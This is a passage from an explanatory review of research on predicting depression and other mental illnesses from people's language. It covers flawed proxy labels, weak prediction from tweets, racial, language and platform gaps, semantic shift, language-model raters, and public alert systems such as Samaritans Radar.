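The followers of a support account include relatives, charity workers and clinicians as well as patients. The follower model had learned to recognise the language of people who discuss mental illness in public, which the patients rarely did. The word "I'm", for example, counted as a sign of health in the follower model but as a sign of schizophrenia in the patient model. The follower model's labels therefore had poor construct validity, meaning that they did not capture what they were supposed to.

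The checked model's labels were better, but the psychiatrists saw only what people had chosen to post, with no medical histories or interviews. A psychiatrist can tell from 21 tweets that someone is probably not joking about a diagnosis, but cannot tell whether the diagnosis was right.

### How much 29 people can show

The test group was so small that each healthy volunteer accounted for 11 percentage points of specificity. A standard formula for the uncertainty of an AUC gives a 95% range of about 0.67 to 0.97 for the patient model and about 0.28 to 0.74 for the checked model, so the checked model might do moderately well on a different set of patients. The follower model's range, roughly 0.01 to 0.39, is entirely below 0.5, the AUC expected from guessing, so chance is unlikely to explain its failure.

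The difference in platforms is a bigger complication. Ernala and colleagues trained the three proxy models on tweets, but 99% of the posts from the patients and healthy volunteers came from Facebook. The patient model was trained on the same mix of platforms it was tested on, which gave it an advantage unrelated to the quality of its labels. It also had far more text to learn from. The median patient had written about 28,500 posts, compared with 320 for the median follower of the support account.

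The researchers checked for this by comparing embeddings of the words from each site, on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. The similarity between Facebook and Twitter was 0.98 for the patients and 0.84 for the healthy volunteers, and they concluded that the two sites could be combined. This is weak evidence, because the same kind of measure put the self-report users' tweets at 0.98 similarity to the patients' posts, and the self-report model still did badly on the patients. Only 15 patients had supplied Twitter data, which is too few to separate the effect of the labels from the effect of the platform. The drop from 0.95 to 0.20 probably reflects both.

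The patient model distinguished people in psychiatric treatment from people with no disorder, in a group where more than two-thirds were ill. If it scored a population in which 1% had schizophrenia, only about 6% of the people it flagged would have the disorder.

### A year of tweets and nine questionnaires

Kelley, Ní Mhaonaigh and colleagues (2022) ran a much larger test, on depression, in *Machine learning of language use on Twitter reveals weak and non-specific predictions*. They recruited 1,006 Twitter users, nearly all through a website that pays people for small online tasks. Each person completed one questionnaire on depression and eight on other aspects of mental health, and let the researchers collect up to a year of their tweets, retweets and likes. The researchers counted words by LIWC category, trained a regression model on 70% of the people and tested it on the other 30%.

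The model explained 2.5% of the variance in depression scores. Variance measures how far people's scores spread around the average. A perfect model would explain 100% of it, and a model that gave everyone the average score would explain none. The spread that remains after a prediction, as a share of the original, is the square root of the unexplained part:

√(1 − 0.025) ≈ 0.987

If Joan had been in the test group, knowing her predicted score would have narrowed the range of her likely true scores by a little over 1%.

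Age and gender alone explained 3.9% of the variance, more than the tweets alone did. Adding the tweets raised this to 4.5%.

Kelley and colleagues also predicted whether or not each person was depressed, as most researchers do, using an established cut-off to define depression. The AUC was between 0.56 and 0.59, depending on the method and on how many people they included. When they included only the 476 people who had written the most, to match the number in the 2013 Twitter study by De Choudhury and colleagues, accuracy was 59%. Kelley and colleagues give 68% for the earlier study. The 2013 study had twice as many posts per person, which probably helped. It also used cross-validation over its whole data set, which is more likely to exaggerate accuracy than a test on people set aside from the start.

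Even among the quarter of participants with the most Twitter data, the model explained only about 4% of the variance.

### Depression or something else?

Kelley and colleagues then used the depression model, without any changes, to predict the scores on the other eight questionnaires.

| Questionnaire | Variance that the depression model explained |
|---|---|
| Generalised anxiety | 4.1% |
| Schizotypy | 3.5% |
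| Depression | 2.5% |
| Social anxiety | 2.5% |
| Eating disorders | 1.1% |
| Obsessive-compulsive disorder | 1.1% |
| Apathy | 0.8% |
| Alcohol abuse | None |
| Impulsivity | None |

Schizotypy is a set of traits, such as unusual beliefs and perceptions, that resemble mild symptoms of schizophrenia. The model was trained only on depression scores, yet it predicted anxiety and schizotypy slightly better than depression. The differences are small enough to be noise, but there is no sign that the model learned anything specific to depression.

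This is partly because these conditions often occur together. Kelley and colleagues cite research in which people with major depression were 8.2 times as likely as others to have generalised anxiety. Most studies would not detect this overlap, because they compare people who have one disorder with people who have none. Any difference between ill and well people then looks like a sign of the disorder under study.

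Researchers have long treated the use of "I" and "my" as a marker of depression. Kelley and colleagues trained models for each questionnaire 100 times and counted how often each feature was chosen. First-person singular pronouns appeared in 66% of the depression models, but in all of the models for generalised anxiety and nearly all of those for eating disorders. When the researchers removed the overlap between broad groups of symptoms, these pronouns were most closely associated with compulsive behaviour and intrusive thoughts. Posting at night was not specific to depression either. It was also associated with apathy, obsessive-compulsive symptoms, schizotypy and, most strongly, impulsivity.

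This lack of specificity does little harm if a flag only prompts a doctor to ask questions, but it matters more if software chooses which treatment to suggest.

### Labels that come from the posts themselves

Kelley and colleagues also labelled participants by keyword, counting someone as depressed if any of their posts contained a word beginning with "depress". This labelled 44% of participants as depressed. They then deleted all tweets from any day on which such a word appeared, so that the model could not rely on those words, and trained a new model on the rest. Its AUC was 0.83, compared with about 0.57 for the same type of model when the questionnaire defined depression.

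The participants and their tweets were the same. The only change was in who counted as depressed, so the improvement does not come from detecting illness better.

The test is circular because the researchers made the label from people's posts, and the model then predicted that label from the same people's posts. Deleting the days that contain the keyword does not solve this, because someone who tweets about depression on Monday is likely to tweet about feelings or therapy on Thursday. People who post a lot also have more chances to use the keyword at least once, and the model's features included the number of words each person wrote. The model could therefore do well by recognising people who post a lot, or who post about mental health.

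Only half of the people in the keyword group scored above the questionnaire's cut-off for depression. Judged by the questionnaire, a model that reproduced the keyword label perfectly would therefore be wrong about half of the people it flagged. It would also rate depressed people who never used the word as healthy, and those ratings would count as correct under the keyword label.

Many published results may be more inflated than this one. Di Cara found that papers often did not make clear whether researchers removed their search terms before training. If researchers labelled people as depressed for using "depress" five times and then left the word in the training data, the model could reach high accuracy by counting it.

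Labels based on statements such as "I was diagnosed with depression" create a similar problem to keywords, although they look safer. *Contextual Gaps in Machine Learning for Mental Illness Prediction* (2023) examines this kind of label by combining a trained model with a qualitative study of the data. The model's F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value into a single number with a maximum of 1, was 0.91, an excellent result by the usual standards of the field. The qualitative study found that the training data represented only a narrow range of experiences of diagnosis, and that this produced paradoxes in the model's behaviour. The F1 score did not reveal them because the researchers had calculated it from the same kind of label.

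Kelley and colleagues point out that people who announce a diagnosis on Twitter have already received one and are not hiding it. Training data drawn from these announcements therefore largely leave out the people early detection should reach, those who have never seen a doctor or who don't want anyone to know.

### Is a weak prediction a useless one?

Kelley and colleagues think that tweets are already useful for testing theories of how depression develops. Their predictions for individuals were weak, but this is normal in mental health science. They cite work in which adverse childhood experiences, a well-established risk factor, predicted mental health problems at age 18 with an AUC of only 0.58. Such experiences raise the average risk in a group without revealing much about any one member. In research on brain scans and mental illness, no reliable correlation was higher than 0.16, the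 correlation that Kelley and colleagues found for tweets. They expect that useful predictions about individuals will need several sources of data together.

Kelley and colleagues oppose using social media for diagnosis, both because of privacy and because the predictions are poor. They also think that people do not yet need to worry about their tweets accidentally revealing their mental health, but they base this on word counts from a single platform. They mention evidence that Facebook is more revealing than Twitter and suggest that private messages might be more revealing still. *Natural Language Response Formats for Assessing Depression and Worry* cites a correlation of 0.39 between Facebook posts and depression scores, which corresponds to about 15% of the variance. Weak predictions also do not protect people's privacy unless everyone knows that they are weak.

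A more recent study suggests that the weak link is not limited to Twitter or to young people. For *Naturalistic Online Language as a Marker of Depression*, Rutter, Edinger and colleagues (2026) recruited 210 Bluesky users and 688 Reddit users, all aged 50 and over. They scored how positive or negative each person's posts were, using a dictionary of emotional words with rules for things such as negation. On Bluesky, people who had ever had a diagnosis of depression wrote slightly more negatively (correlation −0.16). On Reddit, the association between negative posts and current symptoms was small, and it was no longer statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

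The timing of the data explains some of this. The Bluesky users were 57 on average, and those with depression had received their diagnosis at 36 on average, so most of their posts came long afterwards. The questionnaire covered only the two weeks before they joined the study.

### Large language models against questionnaires and clinicians

Prompting a large language model requires no proxy labels, so it avoids the circularity in training. Testing is still circular if the test labels are proxies. Recent tests against questionnaires and clinicians' judgments have produced much better results than tests on tweets. But the improvement comes mostly from text in which people answered questions or talked to a chatbot about their mental health, and none of the results below come from a current language model scoring unprompted posts like Joan's.

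*Effectiveness of Chatbots in Mental Health Screening and Assessment* describes two such tests. In one, Lho and colleagues gave a language model sentences that hospital patients had completed in writing. Without any examples to learn from, the model reached an AUC of 0.72 for depression and 0.73 for suicide risk. The best result for depression, 0.84, came from turning the answers into embeddings and training a conventional model on them, and the sentences about how patients saw themselves were the most informative. In the other, Ohse and colleagues had a model estimate the severity of social anxiety from an interview. Its estimates correlated at 0.79 with questionnaire scores. That corresponds to 62% of the variance, compared with 2.5% in Kelley and colleagues' study of tweets, a difference that mostly shows how much it helps to ask people questions.

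Some of the gain comes from better models. In Chen and colleagues' recordings of doctors' visits, the language model was much more accurate than word counting when both used only the patients' words.

*Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment* uses the ratings of an expert panel, rather than a questionnaire, as its reference standard. Ten language models read transcripts of three simulated psychiatric interviews, covering depression, mania and schizophrenia, and rated 100 symptoms and signs from a standard list. For comparison, 108 early-career clinicians watched the full recordings and rated the same items. The best models, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, agreed with the experts on 72% of the items and outperformed 64% of the clinicians.

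| Simulated interview | Accuracy of GPT-5.1 | Average accuracy of the clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Depression | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Mania | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.60 | 0.58 |

Clinicians tended to err by seeing symptoms that the experts did not, while the models more often answered that an item could not be assessed. That answer was reasonable for signs that only a video could show, but the models also gave it more often for items that the text did cover, in 19.4% of cases compared with 11.4% for the clinicians.

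This is the strongest evidence that a language model can do part of a clinician's work, but it comes from three performances. The interviews supplied the questions, so the test did not show whether a model could decide what to ask. It also covered only the rating of symptoms, which comes before a diagnosis. *The MADRS Pipeline* (2026) proposes a use that fits these limits. In clinical trials of depression treatments, software would transcribe the interview, sort the transcript by the symptoms on a standard rating scale and estimate the severity of each one to support the clinician who gives the rating.

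For *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (2026), 766 people donated their ChatGPT conversations and completed the PHQ-8, which is the PHQ-9 without its question about suicidal thoughts. Of these, 195 scored 10 or more. These data could have been used to test predictions from ordinary chatbot use, but the researchers only compared groups and ruled out classifying individual users.

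*Smartphone language and resting-state EEG indicators of self-focused attention* concerns future illness. The researchers followed 126 adolescents for about a year and collected nearly 100,000 words per person from their phones. At the start, 66 had recovered from an earlier depression and 60 had never had a disorder. During the year 29 had an episode of major depression, and 28 of them had been depressed before. Asking each adolescent "Have you been depressed before?" would have identified those 28 and wrongly flagged 38 of the 97 who stayed free of major depression, equivalent to an AUC of about 0.79. Language analysis is worth the intrusion only if it predicts depression better than that question does.

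### Accurate models that disagree about the same person

The most detailed recent test suggests that depression ratings can have a good AUC and still reflect the rater more than the patient, which matters a great deal to the person being scored. In *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, Lin (2026) used 880 "raters" to score each of 189 interviews between an animated interviewer and adults who had completed the PHQ-8. Each rater combined one of 11 language models with a way of wording the request, an answer format and a method of turning the answer into a score, all choices that a developer might reasonably make.

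The raters' AUCs ranged from 0.34 to 0.88, with a median of 0.75. Lin found that two raters drawn at random from the 540 with an AUC of at least 0.70 placed 40% of the participants on opposite sides of the PHQ-8 cut-off. In scores that summed individual symptoms, the choice of model explained 30% of the variance and stable differences between participants explained 10.5%.

Most of the disagreement arose because some models consistently gave higher scores than others. Typical set-ups of Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B had almost the same AUC, 0.81 and 0.80. But out of every 100 people, 30 of whom were above the questionnaire's cut-off, Qwen flagged 24 and missed 14 of the 30, while Mistral flagged 80 and missed one. Details with no clinical meaning also had large effects. For raters that answered with the letters A to D, reversing the letters so that A meant "nearly every day" instead of "not at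 all" changed the share of people flagged by a median of 21 percentage points.

A developer can fix some of these problems by adjusting the models' thresholds. Lin used questionnaire scores from 40 participants to reset each threshold so that the model flagged about the right number of people, then tested the models on the remaining participants. Accuracy rose from 61% to 75%, and disagreement fell from 40% to 20%. But about 30% of the participants were above the cut-off, so a program that flagged nobody would have been right about 70% of the time. The remaining disagreement is harder to remove because the models rank people in different orders. If a clinic had a fixed number of appointments, two equally accurate models would select partly different patients.

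The 75 raters whose AUC, sensitivity and specificity were all at least 0.70 disagreed on only 12% of participants. But a clinic could identify these raters only by comparing their scores with questionnaires. Internal consistency, meaning how well a rater's ratings of the separate symptoms agreed with each other, did not show which raters were accurate.

Lin's results also raise Kelley and colleagues' question about which condition a model detects. Only 4% of the raters matched the depression questionnaire significantly better than a PTSD questionnaire. Scores on the two questionnaires correlated at 0.84 in this group, so no model could easily have separated them. But among people below the depression cut-off, those with more PTSD symptoms received more flags than their depression scores would predict. Many studies cannot examine this because of how they choose participants. *Deep learning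 for detecting depression in individuals with and without alexithymia* used interviews with 299 Cantonese speakers, whose diagnoses came from psychiatrists or a structured interview. The study is unusually useful for comparing language models with questionnaires, because people with alexithymia have trouble identifying their own feelings and may fill in questionnaires inaccurately. But it excluded anyone with a history of another psychiatric disorder, so a model only had to distinguish depressed people from healthy ones.

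Lin's models were small, with at most 21 billion parameters, because the licence for the interviews did not allow their text to leave a local computer. The larger models ranked people better, but the share of people that even the largest flagged varied by tens of percentage points depending on the set-up. The models behind commercial chatbots might vary less. No clinicians rated Lin's transcripts, so it is unclear whether clinicians would have agreed more. In the test on simulated interviews, pairs of clinicians disagreed on 35.5% of comparisons, though they were rating 100 separate symptoms and signs rather than making one decision about each patient.

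## Tests across races, platforms and periods

A model's accuracy applies to the people, the website and the years on which its developers tested it. When Ernala and colleagues applied models developed on Twitter users to psychiatric patients, the models lost most of their accuracy, but the labels, the people and the platform had all changed at once. Other researchers have compared races, platforms, languages and years separately, making it easier to see what kind of error each change produces.

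### "I" words and race on Facebook

Rai, Stade and colleagues (2024), in *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race*, tested whether the best-known signs of depression in English hold for both Black and white Americans. They started with 2,179 people who had completed the PHQ-9, stated their race and shared their Facebook posts. They dropped anyone with fewer than 300 words and matched Black and white participants on age and gender, which left 868 people, half of them Black. Three-quarters were women, and the average PHQ-9 score was 7.4, below the usual cut-off of 10. The two groups had written similar amounts, with a median of about 12,600 words for Black participants and 14,300 for white participants.

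In the whole sample, people with higher depression scores used more "I" words (such as "I", "me" and "my"), as earlier research had found, but the link appeared only among white participants. Black participants used more "I" words overall, and their use did not change with the severity of their depression. The researchers considered whether Black participants varied too little in their use of these words for a link to show, but the spread was similar in the two groups.

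A quarter of the words in Joan's 4 a.m. post are "I" words. This is slight evidence of depression if Joan is white, but probably no evidence if she is Black. A model that counts "I" words would raise her score either way. It could therefore give false alarms for Black users who are well, and it could also miss those who are depressed.

Rai and colleagues also looked at topics, groups of words that tend to occur together. Of the topics associated with depression in the whole sample, 23 expressed negative emotion. Five of these (not belonging, self-criticism, worthlessness, feeling like an anxious outsider, and despair) were associated with depression only among white participants. For the other 18, the difference between the races was not statistically significant, so some of the vocabulary of depression may be shared.

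The researchers then trained one set of models on white participants and another on Black participants, and tested each on people from both groups whose posts it had not been trained on. Some models used words, LIWC categories and topics, while others used embeddings from BERT, a language model from 2018. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual PHQ-9 scores.

| Model | Tested on white users | Tested on Black users |
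|---|---|---|
| Words and topics, trained on white users | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Words and topics, trained on Black users | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| BERT embeddings, trained on white users | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| BERT embeddings, trained on Black users | 0.16 | 0.06 |

Penn Today, the University of Pennsylvania's news site, describes the model as "more than three times less predictive" for Black users, which is roughly the ratio between the correlations. The gap in explained variance is wider. The word-and-topic model trained on white users explained about 15% of the variance in white users' scores but less than 2% in Black users' scores. The figure for Black users is close to what Kelley and colleagues got from tweets.

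With 434 people in each group, a standard formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.31 to 0.47 for the correlation of 0.39, and about 0.04 to 0.22 for the correlation of 0.13, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. A fault in the questionnaire is also unlikely to explain it, because earlier studies found that the PHQ-9 measures depression in the same way across racial groups in the United States.

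### Objections to the Facebook study

Rai and colleagues suggested that depression might not show in the language of Black people, or might show in features they had not examined, such as tone of voice and speed of speech. De Freitas (2024) argued in a letter to the same journal, *Do "Black individuals" really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, that the results might have more to do with Facebook than with Black people's language.

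His main point is that Facebook posts are public. Many people hide their feelings there because they fear judgment, and Black people who also face racism have more reason to keep signs of mental illness private. Rai similarly suggested to Penn Today that perceived stigma might keep Black users from showing signs of depression on social media. This would explain why the models failed, but a model that misses a depressed Black user still doesn't help her, whether she hid her feelings or expressed them in words the model doesn't use.

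De Freitas also objected that BERT's training text was only about 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia. Newer models learn from hundreds of billions of words across the internet, probably including more writing by Black people. Wang (2024), in *Large language models for depression prediction*, added that the researchers had used BERT's embeddings unchanged, though training BERT further on the task usually works better.

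Newer models may well do better, as a large language model did on the patients' words in Chen and colleagues' recordings. But BERT's age cannot explain the whole gap, because the models based on words and topics did not use BERT and showed the same pattern. A newer model could also improve predictions for both groups and leave the gap unchanged. Running a current model on the same 868 people and reporting the results by race would test this directly. *Depressive Symptoms Are Associated with Linguistic Features*, a 2026 study, still describes the racial difference as "emerging evidence".

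De Freitas's own research also gave him reason for caution about newer software. Apps responded more appropriately to explicit statements, such as "I want to cut myself", than to vague ones, such as "I just want to suffer". If people who fear judgment tend to hint, such software will miss them more often.

He also pointed out that Black Americans differ among themselves in education, income, family structure, cultural identity and reactions to racism. An average over 434 people could hide a subgroup in which the usual signs work well. A developer would then need to know more than a user's race to choose the right model.

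The model trained on Black users' words did better on white users (0.20) than on Black users (0.13). Wang took this as a reason to doubt the study, because models normally do best on data like their training data. But with groups of this size, the difference could easily be chance. Another plausible explanation is that some words are associated with depression in both groups, but more closely among white people. A model that learned those words from Black users would then predict white users' scores better.

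Rai and colleagues answered both letters in July 2024. In the title of their reply to De Freitas, listed in Amedeo's *Articles published in Proc Natl Acad Sci U S A*, they make the narrower claim that social media language accounts for less of the variation in depression among Black people than among white people. Their data support that claim, but showing that depression is absent from Black people's language would also require studying private messages, conversations and therapy sessions.

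### Gender and race on Twitter

*Gender and Racial Fairness in Depression Research using Social Media* (Aguirre, Harrigian and Dredze, 2021) found a racial gap in two widely used Twitter datasets, CLPsych and Multitask. Both labelled people as depressed if they had posted about a diagnosis. CLPsych had 950 usable accounts and Multitask had 2,800, with some people in both. The datasets were not representative of Twitter users with depression, as white people and women were over-represented. CLPsych's training set contained no Hispanic men.

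The datasets did not record race, so the researchers used software to infer it from each person's tweets and kept only the people the software classified with more than 95% confidence. They combined Black, Asian and Hispanic users into one group because there were so few of them. Then they trained a depression model on each dataset and calculated its F1 score for each group.

On CLPsych the model did worst on women of colour, with an F1 of 0.41, compared with 0.77 for white women. On Multitask it did best on women of colour and worst on men of colour. The table also gives results for the Multitask model trained on equal numbers from each group.

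| Group | F1, all of Multitask | F1, equal numbers from each group |
|---|---|---|
| White women | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Women of colour | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| White men | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Men of colour | 0.45 | 0.48 |

Training on equal numbers from each group roughly halved the gap between white men and men of colour, but mostly by making the model worse for white men. Balancing the data to match national survey estimates of depression instead raised the F1 for men of colour further, to between 0.54 and 0.56, but lowered it to 0.74 for white men. In a separate experiment on CLPsych, errors remained higher for people of colour even when every group supplied the same number of training examples, so a shortage of data explains only part of the problem.

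The reversal between the datasets is hard to interpret. F1 depends partly on how many people in a group are depressed, and the researchers who built CLPsych matched depressed and comparison users on age and gender but not on race, which may explain some of the differences between groups. The software that inferred race was right about 82% of the time before the confidence filter, so it also put some people in the wrong group. A developer who checked fairness on only one of these datasets could have concluded that the wrong group was at risk.

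Gender alone made little difference among white users, at least in Multitask. But women generally used more first-person pronouns than men, whether or not they were depressed, so a model that relies heavily on those words could flag too many women. As in the Facebook study, the link between pronouns and depression was weaker among people of colour. It was absent for men and women of colour in CLPsych, and for men of colour in Multitask.

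Estimates for whole populations can contain the same error. Aguirre and colleagues describe a 2019 study whose models rated Black and Hispanic Twitter users as more likely to be depressed than white users. One large American survey had found no difference between racial groups, and another had found more depression among white people. Mayor and Bietti, in *Language use on Twitter reflects social structure and social disparities*, analysed about 30 million tweets by US county and found more words associated with depression among ethnic minorities. The cause could be greater distress, since poorer counties also scored higher, or a difference in how people write, such as the more frequent use of "I" words by Black Facebook users. County averages cannot distinguish between these explanations, because they do not show whether the people who used the words were depressed.

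Missed cases do more damage where people already get less care. Aguirre and colleagues cite research showing that Black and Hispanic people in the United States are less likely than white people to receive treatment for depression. If a clinic used a model that worked only for white patients to decide whom to offer appointments, it would widen that gap.

### Moving between platforms

In *Do Models of Mental Health Based on Social Media Data Generalize?*, Harrigian, Aguirre and Dredze (2020) trained depression models on one social media platform and tested them on others, where the models lost a substantial part of their accuracy. They also found confounding factors, which are differences between the groups unrelated to depression that can make a model look better than it is.

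Datasets from different platforms usually label depression differently. One of the common Reddit datasets counts anyone who started a thread in a depression forum as depressed, while the Twitter datasets rely on statements about a diagnosis. So when a model is trained on one platform and tested on the other, both the people labelled depressed and the style of writing change.

Models can perform nearly as well on new data from the same platform. *Neuro-semantic graph fusion for explainable depression risk trajectory mapping*, a 2026 study, trained a model on 232,074 posts from a suicide detection dataset and reported an F1 of 0.91, and 0.88 on a separate Reddit dataset. But the researchers had relabelled posts about suicide as signs of depression risk, and they acknowledge that they haven't tested the model on other platforms, people who don't write in English or clinically diagnosed patients.

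Many developers do not test their models on outside data. *Use and Performance of Language-based Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* lists ten studies, four of which tested the model on data other than its training data. One of the four used a set of interviews and an extended version of the same set, so the two tests were not very different. The F1 was 0.88 on one and 0.86 on the other.

### Other languages

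The association between "I" words and depression comes mostly from research in English. *Linguistic markers for major depressive disorder* (Trifu and colleagues, 2024) compared Romanian patients who had major depression with people who did not, using a Romanian version of the LIWC dictionary and a depression scale that clinicians fill in. The patients' sentences were structured differently from other people's, but first-person pronouns appeared more often in the plural ("we") than in the singular ("I"), according to the editorial *Depression across cultures and linguistic identities*.

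Rai and colleagues found that in English, people with lower depression scores used "we" more, the opposite of the pattern in these Romanian patients. A model that applied the English pattern to them would tend to miss their depression. Grammar may be part of the reason for the difference, because Romanian verb endings show who is speaking and people often leave out the word for "I".

Some signs may carry over between languages. *This and that in depression*, a 2025 study, used a task in which people choose between words such as "this" and "that". English speakers with more depressive symptoms had been more likely to choose the nearer form, "this", for things with negative associations. A model trained on answers in seven languages reliably distinguished people who reported depression from those who did not. Some languages had far more participants than others, so good results in the larger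 groups could hide poor ones in the smaller. The task also gives everyone the same choices, so their answers are easier to compare than their posts.

Developers have much less data outside English. *Detecting Signs of Depression in Tweets in Spanish* (Leis, Ronzano and colleagues, 2019) had 90 Twitter users in its depressed group. The depressed group in one of the standard English datasets, from Reddit, has more than 14,000 users.

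### When words change meaning

In August 2019, people on social media suddenly used the word "suicide" much more often because they were discussing the death of the financier Jeffrey Epstein. In March 2020, "panic", "isolated" and "vulnerable" became more common because people were writing about toilet paper shortages, the pandemic and people at medical risk. Harrigian and Dredze (2022), in *The Problem of Semantic Shift in Longitudinal Monitoring of Social Media*, use these examples to explain why researchers disagreed about mental health during the pandemic. One model estimated that depression among Reddit users had risen by more than 50%, while an analysis of three Reddit support forums suggested the opposite.

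To find words whose meaning had changed, the researchers built embeddings for each period and compared each word's nearest neighbours:

stability = number of the k nearest words that are the same in both periods / k

If k is 100, and 30 of the 100 words closest to "isolated" in 2019 are still among its 100 closest in 2020, its stability is 0.3. Its closest words might have included "lonely" and "withdrawn" before the pandemic and "quarantined" after it began.

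Removing words whose meanings had shifted over time did little for accuracy in most tests. When the researchers trained a model on tweets from 2012–2013 and tested it on tweets from 2015–2016, the F1 score was 0.70 with the simplest choice of vocabulary, 0.775 with words common to both periods, and 0.783 with the words whose meanings were most stable. On Reddit, the choice of vocabulary barely affected accuracy. But including even a few unstable words could substantially change the estimated trend in depression, although models with and without them had performed about equally well on past data.

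Accuracy figures can hide this kind of error because many of them measure how well a model separates people at one time. If everybody starts writing "isolated", everybody's score rises and the ranking may stay the same, but more people will cross a fixed threshold. Suppose a clinic flags people at 0.7 and Joan scores 0.62. If the word adds 0.5 to the sum z in the logistic formula, her score becomes 0.73, and the clinic flags her for writing about a quarantine at the depot.

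Trends for a whole population can also hide differences between groups. Harrigian and Dredze note that the US suicide rate held steady or fell overall after the pandemic began, falling among white people but rising among ethnic and racial minorities.

### Diagnoses that are years old

People's language changes over time, and people also recover from depression, but datasets built from statements about a diagnosis usually treat the depression as permanent. In *Then and Now*, Harrigian and Dredze (2022) collected tweets up to 2021 from the people in the CLPsych dataset, more than five years after the depressed group had disclosed a diagnosis. They found new data for 444 of the 477 depressed users but only 172 of the 872 in the comparison group. They divided the tweets into three periods, then trained a model on each period and tested it on all three, using 250 posts per person each time.

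| Trained on | AUC on 2012–2015 | AUC on 2015–2018 | AUC on 2018–2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–2015 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| 2015–2018 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| 2018–2021 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.68 |

When models were trained and tested on tweets from the same period, they did best on the original period, around the time of the disclosures. Later results may have been worse because some people had recovered, making their labels less accurate, or because the later tweets contained fewer signs of depression. The experiment could not distinguish between these explanations. On tweets from 2018–2021, the model trained on the oldest tweets did as well as the one trained on that period, so developers who update a model with recent posts may gain nothing if they keep the old labels.

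The small drop is surprising if many of these people had recovered. The models may partly be detecting the kind of person who announces a diagnosis, and Harrigian and Dredze found more evidence of such personality-related bias in the data. The depressed group had disproportionately many fan accounts for Harry Styles and Demi Lovato, partly because fans discussed the mental health of young celebrities. The comparison group had an unusual number of daily horoscopes. Without filtering, a model could learn to treat horoscopes as a sign of good health and keep flagging a fan long after any depression had passed.

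Relying on people to disclose a diagnosis may also contribute to the racial gap. Aguirre and colleagues point out that cultural attitudes to talking about mental health affect whether people report a diagnosis. Communities where people keep a diagnosis private will supply fewer examples of depression, and some of their depressed members will end up in the comparison group.

### Sad stories and happy ones

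A person's language can show signs of depression in one kind of writing but not in another. *Depressive Symptoms Are Associated with Linguistic Features* examined young adults' stories about their own lives and found that depressive symptoms were associated with the language of stories about negative events, but not of stories about positive ones. A model that looks for these signs could miss a depressed person who posts mainly about holidays, as happened to one of Ernala and colleagues' patients. It could also wrongly flag a pupil who wrote a sad story for homework.

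Few of these studies counted false alarms and missed cases separately, so most of the entries in this table are inferences from their results.

| What changes | Likely error | False alarm or missed case | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racial group | The score barely follows severity among Black users, and "I" words raise it for people who are well | Both | Depressed Black users who get no offer of help, and healthy ones who receive a flag |
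| Language | The model applies English pronoun patterns to a language where they differ | Mostly missed cases | Depressed people who write in that language |
| Platform | The model mistakes one site's style or membership for a sign of illness or health | Both | Users of any site the developers did not test |
| Period: words | News events give words such as "panic" a new meaning | False alarms | People writing about the news, and health officials relying on an inflated trend |
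| Period: diagnoses | The training label outlasts the illness | False alarms | People who have recovered |
| Genre of writing | The model mistakes the subject for the writer's state of mind | False alarms in sad stories, missed cases in cheerful posts | Pupils and fiction writers, and depressed people who post about happy things |
| Who chose to disclose | The model learns the habits of people who announce a diagnosis | Mostly missed cases | People who have told nobody or never seen a doctor |

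## Alerts on social media and in chatbots

An alert is a message sent to another person because software flagged someone's writing. In a research paper, a wrong score only lowers an average, but a wrong alert can bring an anxious friend or a police officer to the door of someone who is well. If no alert is sent when one is needed, a family may believe that nothing is wrong.

Three organisations have run alert systems on ordinary people's writing and publicly explained how they work. Samaritans, a British suicide prevention charity, ran its system on Twitter for nine days in 2014. Facebook started its system in 2017. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has sent alerts to parents of teenage users since 2025 and to contacts chosen by adult users since May 2026. The systems look for signs that someone is in distress or thinking about suicide, and none of the organisations claims to diagnose anybody.

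| | Samaritans Radar | Facebook | ChatGPT: parents | ChatGPT: Trusted Contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose writing does the software read? | Everyone a subscriber followed on Twitter | Nearly everyone who posts, outside the EU | Teenagers with an account linked to a parent's | Adults who have named a contact |
| Did they agree? | No | Not separately | The teenager can see the link and end it | Yes |
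| What triggers an alert? | Words and phrases on a list | The post, the comments on it and its timing | Signs of serious risk of self-harm, and later other risks | Talk of suicide that suggests a serious safety concern |
| Who hears about it? | The subscriber | Facebook's reviewers, and sometimes the emergency services | The parent | The chosen contact |
| Does a person check first? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
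| Known error rate | None | None | None, but outside testers found missed alerts | None |

### Samaritans Radar

Samaritans launched Radar on 29 October 2014. Anyone with a Twitter account could sign up on the charity's website, and the software then searched the tweets of everyone they followed for words and phrases on a list. *Twitter, Apps, and Depression*, a post on Oxford University's Practical Ethics blog, gives "help me", "I feel so alone" and "nobody cares about me" as examples of phrases it might pick up. When a tweet matched, Radar emailed the subscriber a link to it and advice on offering support.

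At the launch, Samaritans argued that some people post online in the hope that someone will reach out, and that Radar gave their friends a second chance to see a tweet they had missed. The charity cited a 2013 study that found an association between the rate of tweets from people at risk and suicide rates. The study compared US states, so it did not show that matching tweets to a list of phrases can identify which individuals are at risk.

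Radar searched people's tweets without asking or telling them. They could opt out by sending the charity a direct message on Twitter, according to ITPro's *The Samaritans defend Twitter-monitoring app in face of privacy backlash*, but only if they knew the tool existed. Critics feared that people would start to censor their tweets, making Twitter a less safe place to look for support. Anyone could subscribe to the app, including bullies. The Independent's *Samaritans suspends app amidst fears it could be used to troll* reported that a petition against it had gathered more than 1,200 signatures. Some critics told the BBC that the app made people with mental health problems feel more vulnerable.

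Samaritans Radar also drew legal objections. TechRadar's *The Samaritans Radar debacle proved Twitter needs to better understand its users* describes how the app seemed certain to process sensitive personal data without consent, and how the charity running it was unsure who was legally responsible for the data.

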